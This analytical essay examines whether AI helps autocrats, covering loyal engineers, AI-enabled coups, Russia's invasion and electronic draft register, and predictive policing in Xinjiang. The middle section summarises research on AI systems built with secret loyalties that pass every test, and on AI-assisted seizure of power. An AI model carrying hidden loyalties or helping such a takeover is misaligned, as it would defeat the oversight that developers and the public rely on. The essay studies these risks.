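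### The engineers behind the software

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that the project can succeed, because a small staff has to build, maintain and retrain the AI systems, and the ruler cannot judge whether these people are doing their work honestly. He depends on fewer people than before and understands less of what they do. Gunitsky and Schneier call these staff "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected the emperors and later sold the throne to the highest bidder.

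These engineers could betray a ruler without soldiers. They decide which information reaches him, and they could adjust the software to overlook a particular group. During a revolt like the Wagner mercenaries' march on Moscow in 2023, they could let warnings arrive a few hours late or make a camera network fail. Gunitsky compares this to the fall of Nero, whose guard did not have to kill him because it could abandon him for a rival.

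He cites Russia's treatment of its computer specialists in 2022 as evidence that rulers already take such people seriously. When many left after the invasion of Ukraine, the government offered specialists deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages, exempted their employers from taxes, and later excused the specialists from mobilization. This shows that Russia could not easily replace them, but not that the government feared they would stage a coup, since they also kept banks and telephone networks running.

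The argument is stronger when it applies Egorov and Sonin's model. The engineer who reads the alerts first is well placed to see that the ruler is about to fall. A cautious ruler could respond as Saddam did with his army, by splitting the engineers into rival teams, forbidding them to talk to one another and choosing them for loyalty. That would probably make the software worse. He could use a second AI system to watch the first, but somebody would have to maintain the second system too.

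Engineers are still less dangerous than generals in one respect, because they can cut off a ruler's information but can't seize power without someone who commands troops. But three engineers can keep a secret more easily than the officers of an armored division. Rulers who rent AI from foreign companies also risk losing access if the supplier cuts them off.

### If AI can maintain itself

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from a different assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They stress that this goes far beyond the systems of 2025, but note that many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years.

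Davidson and colleagues start from the premise that even dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through society. AI loyal to one person would end that dependence. They imagine an army that rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival country is doing so. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so a ruler might not need to automate the whole army.

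Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without assuming that anybody plans a coup. They argue that governments have had to take some notice of their citizens because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Automated security forces would weaken one of the last checks on a government, the chance that police or troops will refuse to suppress a protest. A ruler with obedient machines would not face the uncertainty that East Germany's leaders had in 1989 about whether their forces would carry out such an order.

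The disagreement is mostly about which jobs AI can do without people. Gunitsky and Schneier assume that it can watch officials and replace clerks but still needs people to maintain it. Davidson and colleagues assume that it can also do the engineers' work, in which case it would replace the digital praetorians too. Gunitsky partly concedes this, since he says only that AI will need engineers "at least for the foreseeable future" and mentions a prominent researcher who expects full autonomy soon.

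An AI system that can repair its own code cannot necessarily do the physical work of policing, such as searching a house. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but they agree that robots would first have to improve a great deal. Until they do, a ruler could replace his analysts and engineers with AI but would still need police officers, who can refuse orders.

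The two accounts are closer on trust. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could replace the staff with obedient AI systems, then order them to build the next generation so that it secretly served him. Saddam could tap his generals' telephones to look for disloyalty, but these new systems could pass every test and end up in an army. This is the praetorian problem again, with the threat coming from the people who build the system instead of those who run it. Full autonomy would free a ruler from depending on the engineers who maintain his machines, but he would still have to trust whoever made them.

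Gunitsky and Schneier describe the present better. At the end of 2026, AI agents still make errors of judgment that people have to catch, and a secret police force that used them without supervision would soon be arresting the wrong people. But Gunitsky and Schneier's objection holds only while rulers need engineers, and AI has improved too quickly for a ruler's opponents to rely on that need lasting. Davidson and colleagues describe a later and less certain situation, in which most of the remaining protection would come from how developers had built the AI systems.

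A ruler may also gain a lot before AI is fully autonomous. If software allowed him to run a police force with 5,000 officers instead of 50,000, he could pay each of them more and vet them more carefully. He could also keep loyal but mediocre commanders and give them AI advisers to plan their battles, which would have suited Saddam. But those advisers could undermine the commanders' loyalty. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a mediocre official stays loyal because he cannot tell which plots will succeed, and a good adviser could tell him. The ruler would need an engineer to make sure the software never answered that question.

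## Russia's failed invasion plan and its electronic draft register

Vladimir Putin kept the Russian army uninformed about his plan to invade Ukraine. Most units received their orders a day or less before they crossed the border on February 24, 2022, and the attack on Kyiv failed within weeks. That fall the Russian government called up about 300,000 reservists with paper summonses, which many men ignored. It has since built an electronic register to find men who ignore a summons and stop them from leaving the country.

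Russia's government calls the invasion a "special military operation" to "demilitarize" and "denazify" Ukraine, and has accused Ukraine of wanting nuclear weapons. Most members of the United Nations condemned the invasion as aggression.

### A plan for a ten-day war

*Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a study for the British defense think tank RUSI, reconstructs the plan from captured orders and Ukrainian military data. Its four authors call it testimony rather than scholarship. It has no citations, and two of them took part in Ukraine's wartime decisions. But it is hardly propaganda, since they conclude that the Russian plan could have worked.

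Russia planned to defeat Ukraine's army in ten days and annex the country by August 2022. In July 2021 the FSB, Russia's main security service, enlarged one of its sections to plan the occupation. The section used surveys that portrayed Ukrainians as politically apathetic, distrustful of their leaders and worried mainly about the economy. That month Putin published an essay arguing that Ukrainians liked Russians and belonged to the same civilization. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, assured the planners that his army could win.

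Russia's planners concluded that a fast enough invasion would make foreign help irrelevant. They thought pro-Russian Ukrainians would speak up once their government was gone, and that whoever controlled the heating, electricity and banks would control the rest of the population.

The surveys may well have been accurate, but people can distrust their president and still fight an invader, so answers about the economy were a poor guide to what Ukrainians would do in a war. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found no sign that anyone had asked what would happen if a key assumption was wrong. They consider the lack of independent review and a fallback plan a worse fault than the FSB's misreading of Ukrainian society.

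Russian intelligence officers had also told their superiors that a network of agents in Ukraine would actively support an invasion. RUSI's *Russia's spy operations have a major weakness* describes their habit of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors, as Chinese officials had exaggerated harvests. Putin did hear at least one doubt, according to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*. The head of foreign intelligence asked him to delay the invasion because the service needed more time to prepare, and he refused.

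### What secrecy gained and cost

The secrecy did deceive Ukraine, which kept about half of its maneuver forces in the eastern region of Donbas, where it expected the main attack. Russia outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1.

Even some deputy heads of branches in the Russian General Staff did not know about the invasion until days before it began. The troops set off short of ammunition, fuel and food, with maps so old that whole towns were missing. Few soldiers expected heavy fighting, and many arrived in towns with unloaded weapons. Units took the same roads and blocked one another at junctions. Some asked residents where they were, and the residents reported them to Ukrainian forces, whose artillery fired on them.

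Bad records weakened Russia's missile strikes. In the first 48 hours Russia struck about 75% of Ukraine's stationary air-defense sites but only about 10% of the mobile ones. It also fired at places that had not been military positions for years. When a target moved, staff apparently added its new location to the list without deleting the old one. Commanders also tended to assume that any strike ordered and carried out had succeeded. Ukrainians exploited this by photographing the wreckage of bombed hangars, printing the image on sheets and sheltering aircraft underneath.

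### Incompetence, resistance and foreign aid

*Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, by the American think tank CSIS, attributes most of the failure to poor planning, logistics and readiness, and also cites Ukrainian resistance and Western aid. Comparing the fronts helps to separate these causes. In the south, Ukraine had no major units guarding the way out of Crimea, and Russian forces took Kherson and Melitopol with little fighting, as planned. At Kharkiv, Ukrainian defenders drove them back with heavy losses. North of Kyiv, the Russians stalled despite greatly outnumbering the Ukrainians.

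Russia's poor preparation therefore did not save places with few defenders. But the outnumbered troops north of Kyiv would have had a much smaller chance against an army that knew where it was going. They also needed skill, and Ukrainian officers had spent eight years preparing for this war.

Foreign aid is a weaker explanation for Russia's failure in the first weeks. Zabrodskyi and colleagues write that two Ukrainian artillery brigades did most to blunt the attack on Kyiv, and they think public accounts give too much credit to anti-tank missiles. Ukraine began to depend on Western supplies in April, when the battle for Kyiv was over. Aid is a much better explanation for why Russia did not win later, since by June Russia's guns were firing ten times as much as Ukraine's.

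A better-run invasion would have subjected Kyiv and most of the country, with millions more people, to an occupation that Russia had planned in detail. The Russian security services had sorted Ukrainians into four groups: people to kill, people to intimidate, neutral people who might be induced to collaborate, and people ready to collaborate. They intended to register the population door to door and send people through "filtration" camps, where officers would question them and open files on them. The BBC reports that in the areas Russia did occupy, the FSB copied the hard drives of government computers to identify supporters of Kyiv to arrest.

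Incompetence protected the people on the FSB's lists, but it also turned a planned quick war into a long one that has killed a great many soldiers. The Moscow Times' *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (2026) ("Conscripts have begun to complain that they cannot leave Russia") cites a CSIS estimate that Russia has lost at least 1.4 million men, including those too badly wounded to fight again. That figure doesn't include Ukraine's losses. A quick Russian victory would probably have killed far fewer soldiers, though executions and a guerrilla war could have followed it.

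### What AI could have done for the planners

AI might have reduced the harm that secrecy did to Russia's planning. Putin's planners could not consult specialists without letting more people know about the invasion. Today they could run a model on their own computers and ask it for the ten most likely ways the plan would fail. AI agents still make errors of judgment, but asking what happens if the Ukrainians fight doesn't require fine judgment. Software could also have prepared separate routes and fuel orders for every battalion and withheld them until the last day. The army would still have needed time to load its trucks, and foreign satellites could have seen it doing so.

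Criticism from a model would have helped only if Putin had wanted it, and he had already turned down his own intelligence chief. Other failures could have been fixed without AI. Up-to-date road maps were free on the internet, and an ordinary database can delete a target's old position when someone enters a new one. The Russians also failed to notice much of Ukraine's military rail traffic, which was three or four trains a day in March 2022. Zabrodskyi and colleagues suspect that Russia had too few satellites. If so, better software for analyzing satellite images would not have helped much, because Russia lacked the images to analyze.

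### The mobilization of September 2022

Putin announced a "partial mobilization" of reservists, mostly men who had already served, on September 21, 2022. Conscripts are young men doing a compulsory year in the army, and Russia has mostly kept them out of the fighting in Ukraine since the first weeks of the invasion.

An official had to hand each man his summons and get a signature, or leave it with his employer or a willing adult relative at the same address. At ten visits a day, 300,000 summonses would take 30,000 working days, even if somebody always opened the door. Reservists had two main ways to avoid mobilization, according to *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. They could go abroad, or they could stay at home and not turn up, for which the maximum penalty was a fine of 3,000 rubles, then about $50. The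 criminal law on draft evasion covered only conscripts.

Enlistment offices also summoned the wrong people. Within days Putin admitted that the offices had called up fathers of large families, men with chronic illnesses and men over the age limit, and told officials to correct the mistakes. The governor of Khabarovsk said his region had sent home about half of the several thousand men who had reported, because they did not meet the criteria. Kazakhstan counted more than 200,000 Russians entering in the first two weeks, though about 147,000 left again in the same period. Many others went to Georgia and elsewhere, and nobody has a reliable total.

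The army still got roughly the number of men it wanted. When a man escaped the draft, the enlistment office could fill his place with someone easier to find, perhaps one whose address was up to date or whose boss signed for the summons. Poor records therefore did more to change who went to the front than to reduce how many went. They also harmed men whom the offices should have exempted.

### How the register catches one man

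The government says the electronic register is meant to automate the delivery of summonses and combat evasion, according to Южный федеральный's *В России заработал реестр повесток* (2026) ("The register of summonses is up and running in Russia"). The government denies preparing another mobilization, and on September 1, 2026, Putin called rumors of one "complete nonsense". PBS News' *Some Russians flee country, citing Ukraine war draft fears* (2026) reports that some people had left the country that year because of the rumors. Meduza argues, based on the register's technical specification, that the government also intends to use it in a mobilization.

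The register brings together information that separate offices used to hold. According to *Electronic military register*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), it includes a man's registered and actual addresses, marriage, education, job, health, property, vehicles, taxes, pension, police record and court history. Border officers can see whether he has a summons. When he returns from abroad, the system automatically informs his enlistment office.

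Under the rules in force in late 2026, the process would go roughly like this for an imaginary 22-year-old who drops out of university:

1. In October his enlistment office learns from the university that he has left, so his student deferment ends.
2. On November 10 the office posts a summons in the register, telling him to report on December 1. The date can be at most 30 days away. He gets a message through Gosuslugi, the government services website, or by email or text. From that day he may not leave Russia.
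3. On November 17 the summons legally counts as delivered, even if he has never opened it.
4. On December 1 he does not appear and becomes liable to a fine of up to 30,000 rubles, ten times the maximum in 2022.
5. On December 21, after 20 more days, he loses the right to drive, borrow money, register a car, buy or sell real estate, or register a business.

A summoned man who wants to travel now has to report to the draft office, because the travel ban lasts until he does. In 2022 an official had to find him. Unlike the wartime Dutch register, which depended on current addresses, the Russian register can be used to penalize a man whose address is out of date, since the penalties take effect wherever he tries to use a bank or an airport.

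If he does report, the army may send him to guard a dangerous stretch of border, and he may be pressured to sign a contract that lets it send him to Ukraine. Радио Свобода's *Если я подписал контракт, значит, меня забили*, from the Russian service of Radio Free Europe, says that human rights groups have received more complaints of such coercion since Russia began processing conscripts year-round in January 2026. Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) says the change was meant to ease enlistment offices' workload and to make a larger call-up easier if necessary.

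### Moscow's cameras

A man who rents a room, has no car and stays in Russia would lose little under these penalties. The state would still have to find him, and in Moscow cameras may help. In April 2023 the city's chief enlistment officer said Moscow would use its video surveillance system to locate conscripts.

Facial recognition software finds a face in the video, converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with others made from photographs of wanted men. If two lists are close enough, it can alert nearby police. An officer at a metro entrance could not remember thousands of faces, so this part of the search does depend on AI.

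It is unclear how much the cameras have helped police find conscripts. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow conscripts issued notices barring them from leaving the country* (2024) cites a rights group, the School of Conscription, which said that police were conducting mass raids, detaining men of draft age at home, in the street and in the metro, and taking them in handcuffs to police stations or an assembly point. Police could detain men in the metro without cameras by stopping every young man who came through, so the raids are weak evidence that the cameras work.

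### Three years of delays

Putin signed the law creating the register on April 14, 2023, according to www1.ru (2024), but almost three years passed before it was in full use. The Moscow Times' *Russia Test Launches Military Summons Website* (2024) describes a trial in three regions in September 2024. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that anyone could access the personal information of people in the system. The government postponed the national launch from November 2024 to January 2025, and the head of the parliamentary defense committee said the database still needed fine-tuning, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Delays Launch of Digital Military Summons Until 2025, Lawmaker Says* (2024).

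The register officially launched nationwide in May 2025, and by the end of October a lawyer, Artem Klyga, had recorded electronic summonses in 20 regions. EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses* reports that border officers stopped or fined some men with summonses but let others through because the summonses did not show up on their system. In December, Klyga said that most men who received a summons could still leave Russia without trouble. The other penalties were not being enforced because nobody had written the rules for activating them. One Meduza reader received a notice in November 2025 that restrictions applied to him, but he continued to take out loans.

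By December 2025, hackers had attacked the company that developed the register. Grigory Sverdlin, an anti-war activist, said they had paralyzed the database for several months. The investigative outlet iStories reported that the breach had revealed a function for quietly deleting certain men's records, cancelling their summonses and hiding them from conscription lists. It is unclear whom the military wanted to protect. If officials use the function for their friends' sons, it would work like the exemptions that well-connected families have long arranged, but would leave less of a paper trail.

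Complaints about travel bans grew after the full launch in March 2026. Between August 18 and 31, 73 conscripts who had tried to cross the border contacted Idite Lesom, Sverdlin's group, which helps men avoid the war. Fifty had got out and 23 had not. These numbers show that enforcement was no longer rare, but they do not give the register's success rate, because men in trouble are more likely to contact such a group and some of those who left had no ban against them.

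The Moscow Times describes cases in which the databases matched poorly. One man checked the register before a flight to Yerevan and found no ban, but the border officer told him there was one, and it appeared in the register a few minutes later. An enlistment office canceled the restrictions on a man from Novosibirsk, but two days later the border guards' system still showed them and he missed another flight. Another man crossed into Kazakhstan by land even though the register showed a ban on him.

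People who obey a summons can also be penalized because of an error in the register. The Moscow Times' *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу по решению военкоматов* (2026) ("Russia begins restricting reservists' travel abroad by decision of enlistment offices") describes a 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region who received a summons in November 2025 to update his records. He reported as ordered, and the office put a mobilization order in his papers. But the register recorded that he had not appeared, and the office banned him from leaving the country. He saw no ban before his trip and learned of it at Krasnodar airport on September 2, 2026. Idite Lesom says he is the first reservist it knows of to be stopped this way by an enlistment office, and that one case does not show a general ban on reservists.

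Other offices are now adding obstacles. Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won't certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026) reports that notaries in Moscow and the Samara region have turned away men who want someone else to represent them at the enlistment office, unless the men can prove that they have no summons. The Interior Ministry may also refuse passport applications from draft-age men who have no military ID, according to Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026). A clerk can carry out either measure by asking for a document, without any technology.

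### What needed AI

Only the cameras in this system need AI. The register matches a man's name to his records, counts 7, 20 and 30 days from a date, and sends a ban to the border. Banks and tax offices have done similar work with ordinary databases for decades. Russia could have built the register before 2022. The main change was that the government had seen hundreds of thousands of men avoid the draft and was willing to pass the laws and connect the offices.

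AI could still improve the register. Much of the delay came from unfinished software and insecure websites, so coding agents could shorten the next project of this kind. Agents could also read old paper files, notice that a man pays for electricity at an address where he is not registered, or check thousands of medical exemptions for signs of forgery. They could not make up for rules that nobody has written, or restore the records of men whom officials had hidden.

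The system's current errors come largely from mismatches between databases, and an AI agent could check for these every night. If one had compared the enlistment offices' visitor logs, the register and the border guards' list, the reservist from Rostov could have caught his flight, and border guards would probably have turned back the man who crossed into Kazakhstan.

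## Predictive policing in Xinjiang and the problem of false alarms

Russia uses its draft register to penalize men who have already ignored a summons. Police in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China, have used a database for predictive policing, the harder job of picking out people who might cause trouble in the future. Many of those people have broken no law. The weakness of this method is that predictions of what someone will do are guesses, even when the computer has a record of what he has done.

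About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. Since late 2016 the government has detained them in large numbers under what it calls the Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that "political education" camps held up to one million people. Officials found some of them through a police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

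### How the platform produces an alert

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's phone app in early 2018 and had a Berlin security company, Cure53, reverse engineer it. They had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they could learn from the app's screens and code what officials had to do, but not how the central system worked or how often it was right.

The platform combines records that machines collect with facts that officials gather in person. Cameras and checkpoints track people and cars, and other devices record the identifying codes of nearby phones. Drivers must swipe an identity card to buy fuel. Officials add a person's height, blood type, religious practices and relatives abroad, often during a home visit. The platform links all this to the person's national identity number and sends an alert when something looks unusual.

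| What triggers the alert | What the officer has to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Whether someone bought an appliance, renovated the house or owns tools with no reasonable domestic use |
| The person buying fuel for a car is not its registered owner | Whether he borrowed the car or bought it without changing the registration |
| A phone, identity card or car stops appearing in the records | Whether, for example, the car is being repaired or the cardholder is in the hospital |
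| Someone stays abroad "too long" | Why he left, whom he knows there and, if he is back, what is on his phone |
| A relative gets a new phone number | Why the relative wanted it |

The app also lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and treats "not socializing with neighbors" as a warning sign. Few of these rules need AI. Much of the platform seems to consist of simple conditions that an ordinary database can apply, such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate". Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised, though it could not rule out more advanced analysis on the central servers. The cameras that recognize faces and license plates do depend on AI.

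### What the officer has to do

An officer receives an alert about electricity use on his phone as an "investigative mission", with the dates and the meter reading. He visits the household, chooses an explanation from a menu and decides whether the police should investigate further. Officials then review lists of suspicious people and decide whom to detain. When the platform recognizes someone at a checkpoint, officers there may have instructions to collect more information, hold the person for questioning or make an immediate arrest.

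All this takes a lot of labor. Since 2014 Xinjiang has sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch people at home. In October 2016 it also began making officials stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. One official said that colleagues had worked so hard to meet the platform's requirements that their eyes were red. Human Rights Watch was unsure how long the authorities could keep this up.

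The app also helps superiors control those officials. It records an officer's location when he submits a report and scores him on his tasks. Unlike China's Zero Trust system, which looked for corrupt officials, it checks whether officials have made their visits. Failing at these tasks is risky, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the campaign also detains officials considered disloyal. The platform therefore strengthens three of the four parts of competence: knowing what is going on, finding people and getting officials to carry out orders.

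Police can penalize some people without arresting them. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention center and moved around freely for a week after his release. Then he tried to enter a shopping mall, an alarm went off, and police took him to a station. They told him that the list changed every day and that he should avoid public places. After he set off a second alarm at a checkpoint, he stayed at home for weeks.

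The Chinese government says it needs such measures against separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has suffered violent attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in its capital, Urumqi, and the government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Most of the behavior that triggers an alert has no clear connection to violence, and the word "terrorism" seems to occur on only one page of the app. This is considerable evidence against the government's description of its systems as precise, though outsiders cannot check how many real plots the platform helped to stop.

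### Language models in policing and censorship since 2025

Much of the work in Xinjiang consisted of reading reports, comparing records and writing down answers, which language models can now do. Chinese police are buying and testing such tools, although there is more published evidence about what companies sell than about how well the tools work.

AI Directory's *China upgrades surveillance network newer AI tools* summarizes a Financial Times investigation based on more than a dozen procurement documents. Local governments are installing systems that let police search video by typing a description and that send alerts about certain behavior. According to The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*, a director at the Chinese company iFlytek said its software could analyze emergency calls and infer whether a caller was hinting at a crime. The company's speech model recognizes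 202 Chinese dialects.

Police also hope AI will make their own offices work better. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that police are exploring the Chinese model DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and report writing. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025), from the People's Public Security University of China, presents the model as a remedy for slow responses and inefficient service.

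Coordination is another weakness. In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a study for the American research organization RAND, Mei (2026) argues that President Xi Jinping centralized authority over internal security without unifying the agencies responsible for it. AI platforms are meant to give the central leadership a better view of those agencies without reorganizing them. Mei calls this a workaround and warns that it may create new vulnerabilities.

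Software already does much of the censoring. *The party's AI*, a report by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes systems that scan posts and delete banned material within seconds. But the researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still hire people for cultural and political judgment. They expect better models to reduce that need. A leaked dataset described in Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) supports this expectation. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship, says a language model trained on the dataset's instructions would be much more efficient and discriminating than keyword filters and manual review.

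AI monitoring is still weak in minority languages. Ryan and colleagues found that the state was paying for models to monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models were not good enough in those languages and companies had little reason to improve them. The state's need for such models has grown since July 2026, when a law on "ethnic unity" took effect. The government says the law promotes progress and a shared national identity, while critics say it forces minorities to assimilate. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) reports that the models Lopez tested would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, which suggests that their controls work poorly in those languages. The result doesn't show how well a police model would detect dissent in them, and Lopez and Ottinger think the state has made progress that has not reached commercial products.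 For now, the models' poor grasp of Kazakh probably protects some people who write in it, but a better model could end that protection.

The government credits AI with making people safer. *AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, says that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and calls AI a main cause. It describes software that detects signs of fraud, such as repeated video calls from unknown accounts, so that police can warn potential victims before they send any money. This benefit is plausible, but the article does not compare places that use more AI with places that use less, so the fall in crime could have other causes.

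### Did facial recognition reduce protest?

Comparing places is difficult because police buy surveillance tools where they expect trouble. A city with many cameras may have many protests even if the cameras work. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to address this problem in *AI-tocracy*.

Beraja and colleagues took 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from a database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020, and matched them with police purchases of facial recognition among nearly three million government contracts. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. Beraja's team then used 18 weather measurements, and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day, to estimate when local conditions favored protest. If facial recognition suppresses unrest, those conditions should produce less unrest where police already have more of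 the technology.

In simplified form, their main estimate is:

Change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × police AI) × protest-friendly weather

In areas where police had an average number of AI contracts, weather one standard deviation (a measure of how much something usually varies) more favorable to protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police had one standard deviation more AI contracts than average, the same weather raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run places buying more technology.

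The one-quarter reduction is in how strongly protests respond to the weather, not in the number of protests. In average weather, the amount of police AI made almost no difference to their number. The basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, although some versions pass the usual 5% test. The contracts show what police bought, not whether they used it, and censorship could affect which protests reached the news, though Beraja and colleagues argue that reports of local unrest were not a main target of censors. The study is a poor guide to Xinjiang because it left out contracts signed by provincial governments, which made up almost 40% of police AI contracts there.

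The study is still the best evidence that AI has helped a government suppress protest, but it does not show that software predicted who would protest. Police could have used the software to identify people who had already been in a crowd, and others may have stayed home because they knew they could be identified.

### The calibration dilemma

Recognizing a known face is much easier than finding an unknown organizer among millions of people. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the second task forces every government into what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A predictive system gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to choose the score above which police should act. Lowering that threshold means the system misses fewer real threats (false negatives) but flags more harmless people (false positives).

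Suppose a region has 10 million people, of whom 1,000 are organizing protests. The software detects 99% of the organizers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- Wrong flags: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, although the software could be described as 99% accurate. Harmless people so outnumber organizers that even a small error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones, even when the software detects nearly every organizer. Changing the threshold for flagging someone only trades false alarms against missed organizers. The first and last rows below use invented error rates to show how this might happen with the same software.

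| Threshold | Organizers caught | Organizers missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 99.9% detection, 5% false alarms | 999 | 1 | 499,950 |
| Middle: 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 990 | 10 | 99,990 |
| High: 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 700 | 300 | 9,999 |

"Correct" here means only that the software did what the government wanted. Organizing a peaceful protest harms nobody, so the 990 are as much victims of repression as the 99,990. A high threshold protects the organizers and reduces police visits to everyone else.

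Anastasopoulos and Lian think both kinds of error hurt governments. False alarms waste officers' time and anger people who had no quarrel with the government, while missed threats leave rulers with a false sense of security. Asking officers to check every flag reduces mistakes but gives up much of the speed that made the software attractive. They expect governments to alternate between tightening control before a sensitive event and loosening it abruptly after a backlash, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash".

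### Health codes and the end of zero-Covid

The paper's main example is China's attempt to eliminate Covid-19. Phone apps gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or leave home. Some people got a red code and had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest about their frozen savings.

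That October, someone hung anti-government banners from a bridge in Beijing. In November, people in several cities protested against lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper. On December 7, the government announced its biggest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, but it also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

The episode shows that the Chinese government sometimes retreats when controls burden too many people. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because lockdowns confined whole neighborhoods regardless of their residents' codes, and economic and administrative strain also contributed to the change of policy. Officials in Henan apparently turned the bank customers' codes red on purpose, so these were not prediction errors, and better software would not have protected the customers.

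### When a government does not mind false alarms

False alarms limit repression only if they harm something the government cares about. In Xinjiang, official documents said that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Human Rights Watch interprets this to mean that the government aimed to detain as many "untrustworthy" people as possible. If the camps held one million people, they held about 77 for each of the 13,000 terrorists the government said it had arrested. Yet the government did not raise the threshold in response.

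Xinjiang also had enough officials to check the flags. Checking all 100,980 in the example would take about one visit for every two of its 200,000 visiting officials. False alarms would overwhelm a workforce of that size only if the software flagged many more people or ran very often. A poorer government with 2,000 officers to spare would need about 50 visits from each and might give up.

How much a government cares about a program's errors probably depends as much on who suffers from them as on how many there are. Health codes and lockdowns affected the ethnic majority in China's largest cities, including people whose cooperation the government needed. The campaign in Xinjiang fell mainly on minorities who had little influence elsewhere in the country and no independent courts to turn to.

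Errors can even help keep people obedient, although Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that arbitrary punishment eventually makes people angry by teaching them that compliance won't keep them safe. People in Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they didn't know which phone content was illegal, and many avoided saying anything of substance to relatives or online. Uncertainty about the rules made them more careful than a precise list of banned apps would have.

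Poor prediction seems to have added to the harm in Xinjiang. Crude rules gave officials grounds to suspect people who had borrowed a car or used WhatsApp. Accurate software might have spared most of them if the government had wanted to catch only violent attackers. But if it wanted to frighten or assimilate a whole population, accuracy would have made little difference to how many people it detained.

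### How far better models would reduce the error

Whether false alarms outnumber correct flags depends on the error rate as well as on how rare the events are, and error rates can fall. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless person in 1,000 instead of one in 100, there would be 9,999 false alarms. At one in 10,000, there would be about 1,000, and half the flags would be correct. Police could find that level of accuracy useful even though it is imperfect.

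A second check would also help. Suppose AI agents read the full file of everyone the first program had flagged, cleared 95% of the harmless people and kept 95% of the organizers. The police would be left with about 940 organizers and 5,000 others, so roughly one in six of the remaining flags would be correct. At two hours a file, this review would take about 115 person-years of human work, but agents could finish it in days. Human review would no longer have to be the bottleneck that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe. This calculation is valid only if the files contain new information. If the agents only reread the records that caused the first alert, they would repeat many of the first program's mistakes.

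Missing information is a more durable limit than computing power. Most people who join a protest had not decided to do so a month earlier, so no record from that time can show their decision. Software also has few known organizers to learn from, and censored training data makes the problem worse. Once people know what triggers an alert, they use coded language or leave their phones at home. The police can treat the evasion itself as suspicious, as Xinjiang's platform does when a phone disappears from the network, but this also puts people with broken phones under suspicion.

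Companies that sell these systems have a reason to hide such limits. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a Beijing trade fair advertised cameras as able to measure a suspect's vital signs and even his "core motivation". A camera may well detect a fast pulse, but an innocent person can also have one out of fear of the police.

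Better models will therefore probably help more with finding people who have already said or done something than with predicting who will act. That is still a large change. Police can use cheap language models to search private messages for anyone who has already proposed a meeting, and these people may be much easier to identify than people who might propose one next year.

### Enforcement still needs people

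Even with a perfect list of organizers, police still have to arrest them. This is Lian's last-mile problem, that "seeing is not enforcing". AI may even leave fewer officers available to make the arrests. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and gave a larger share of the new recruits desk jobs instead of patrol duties.

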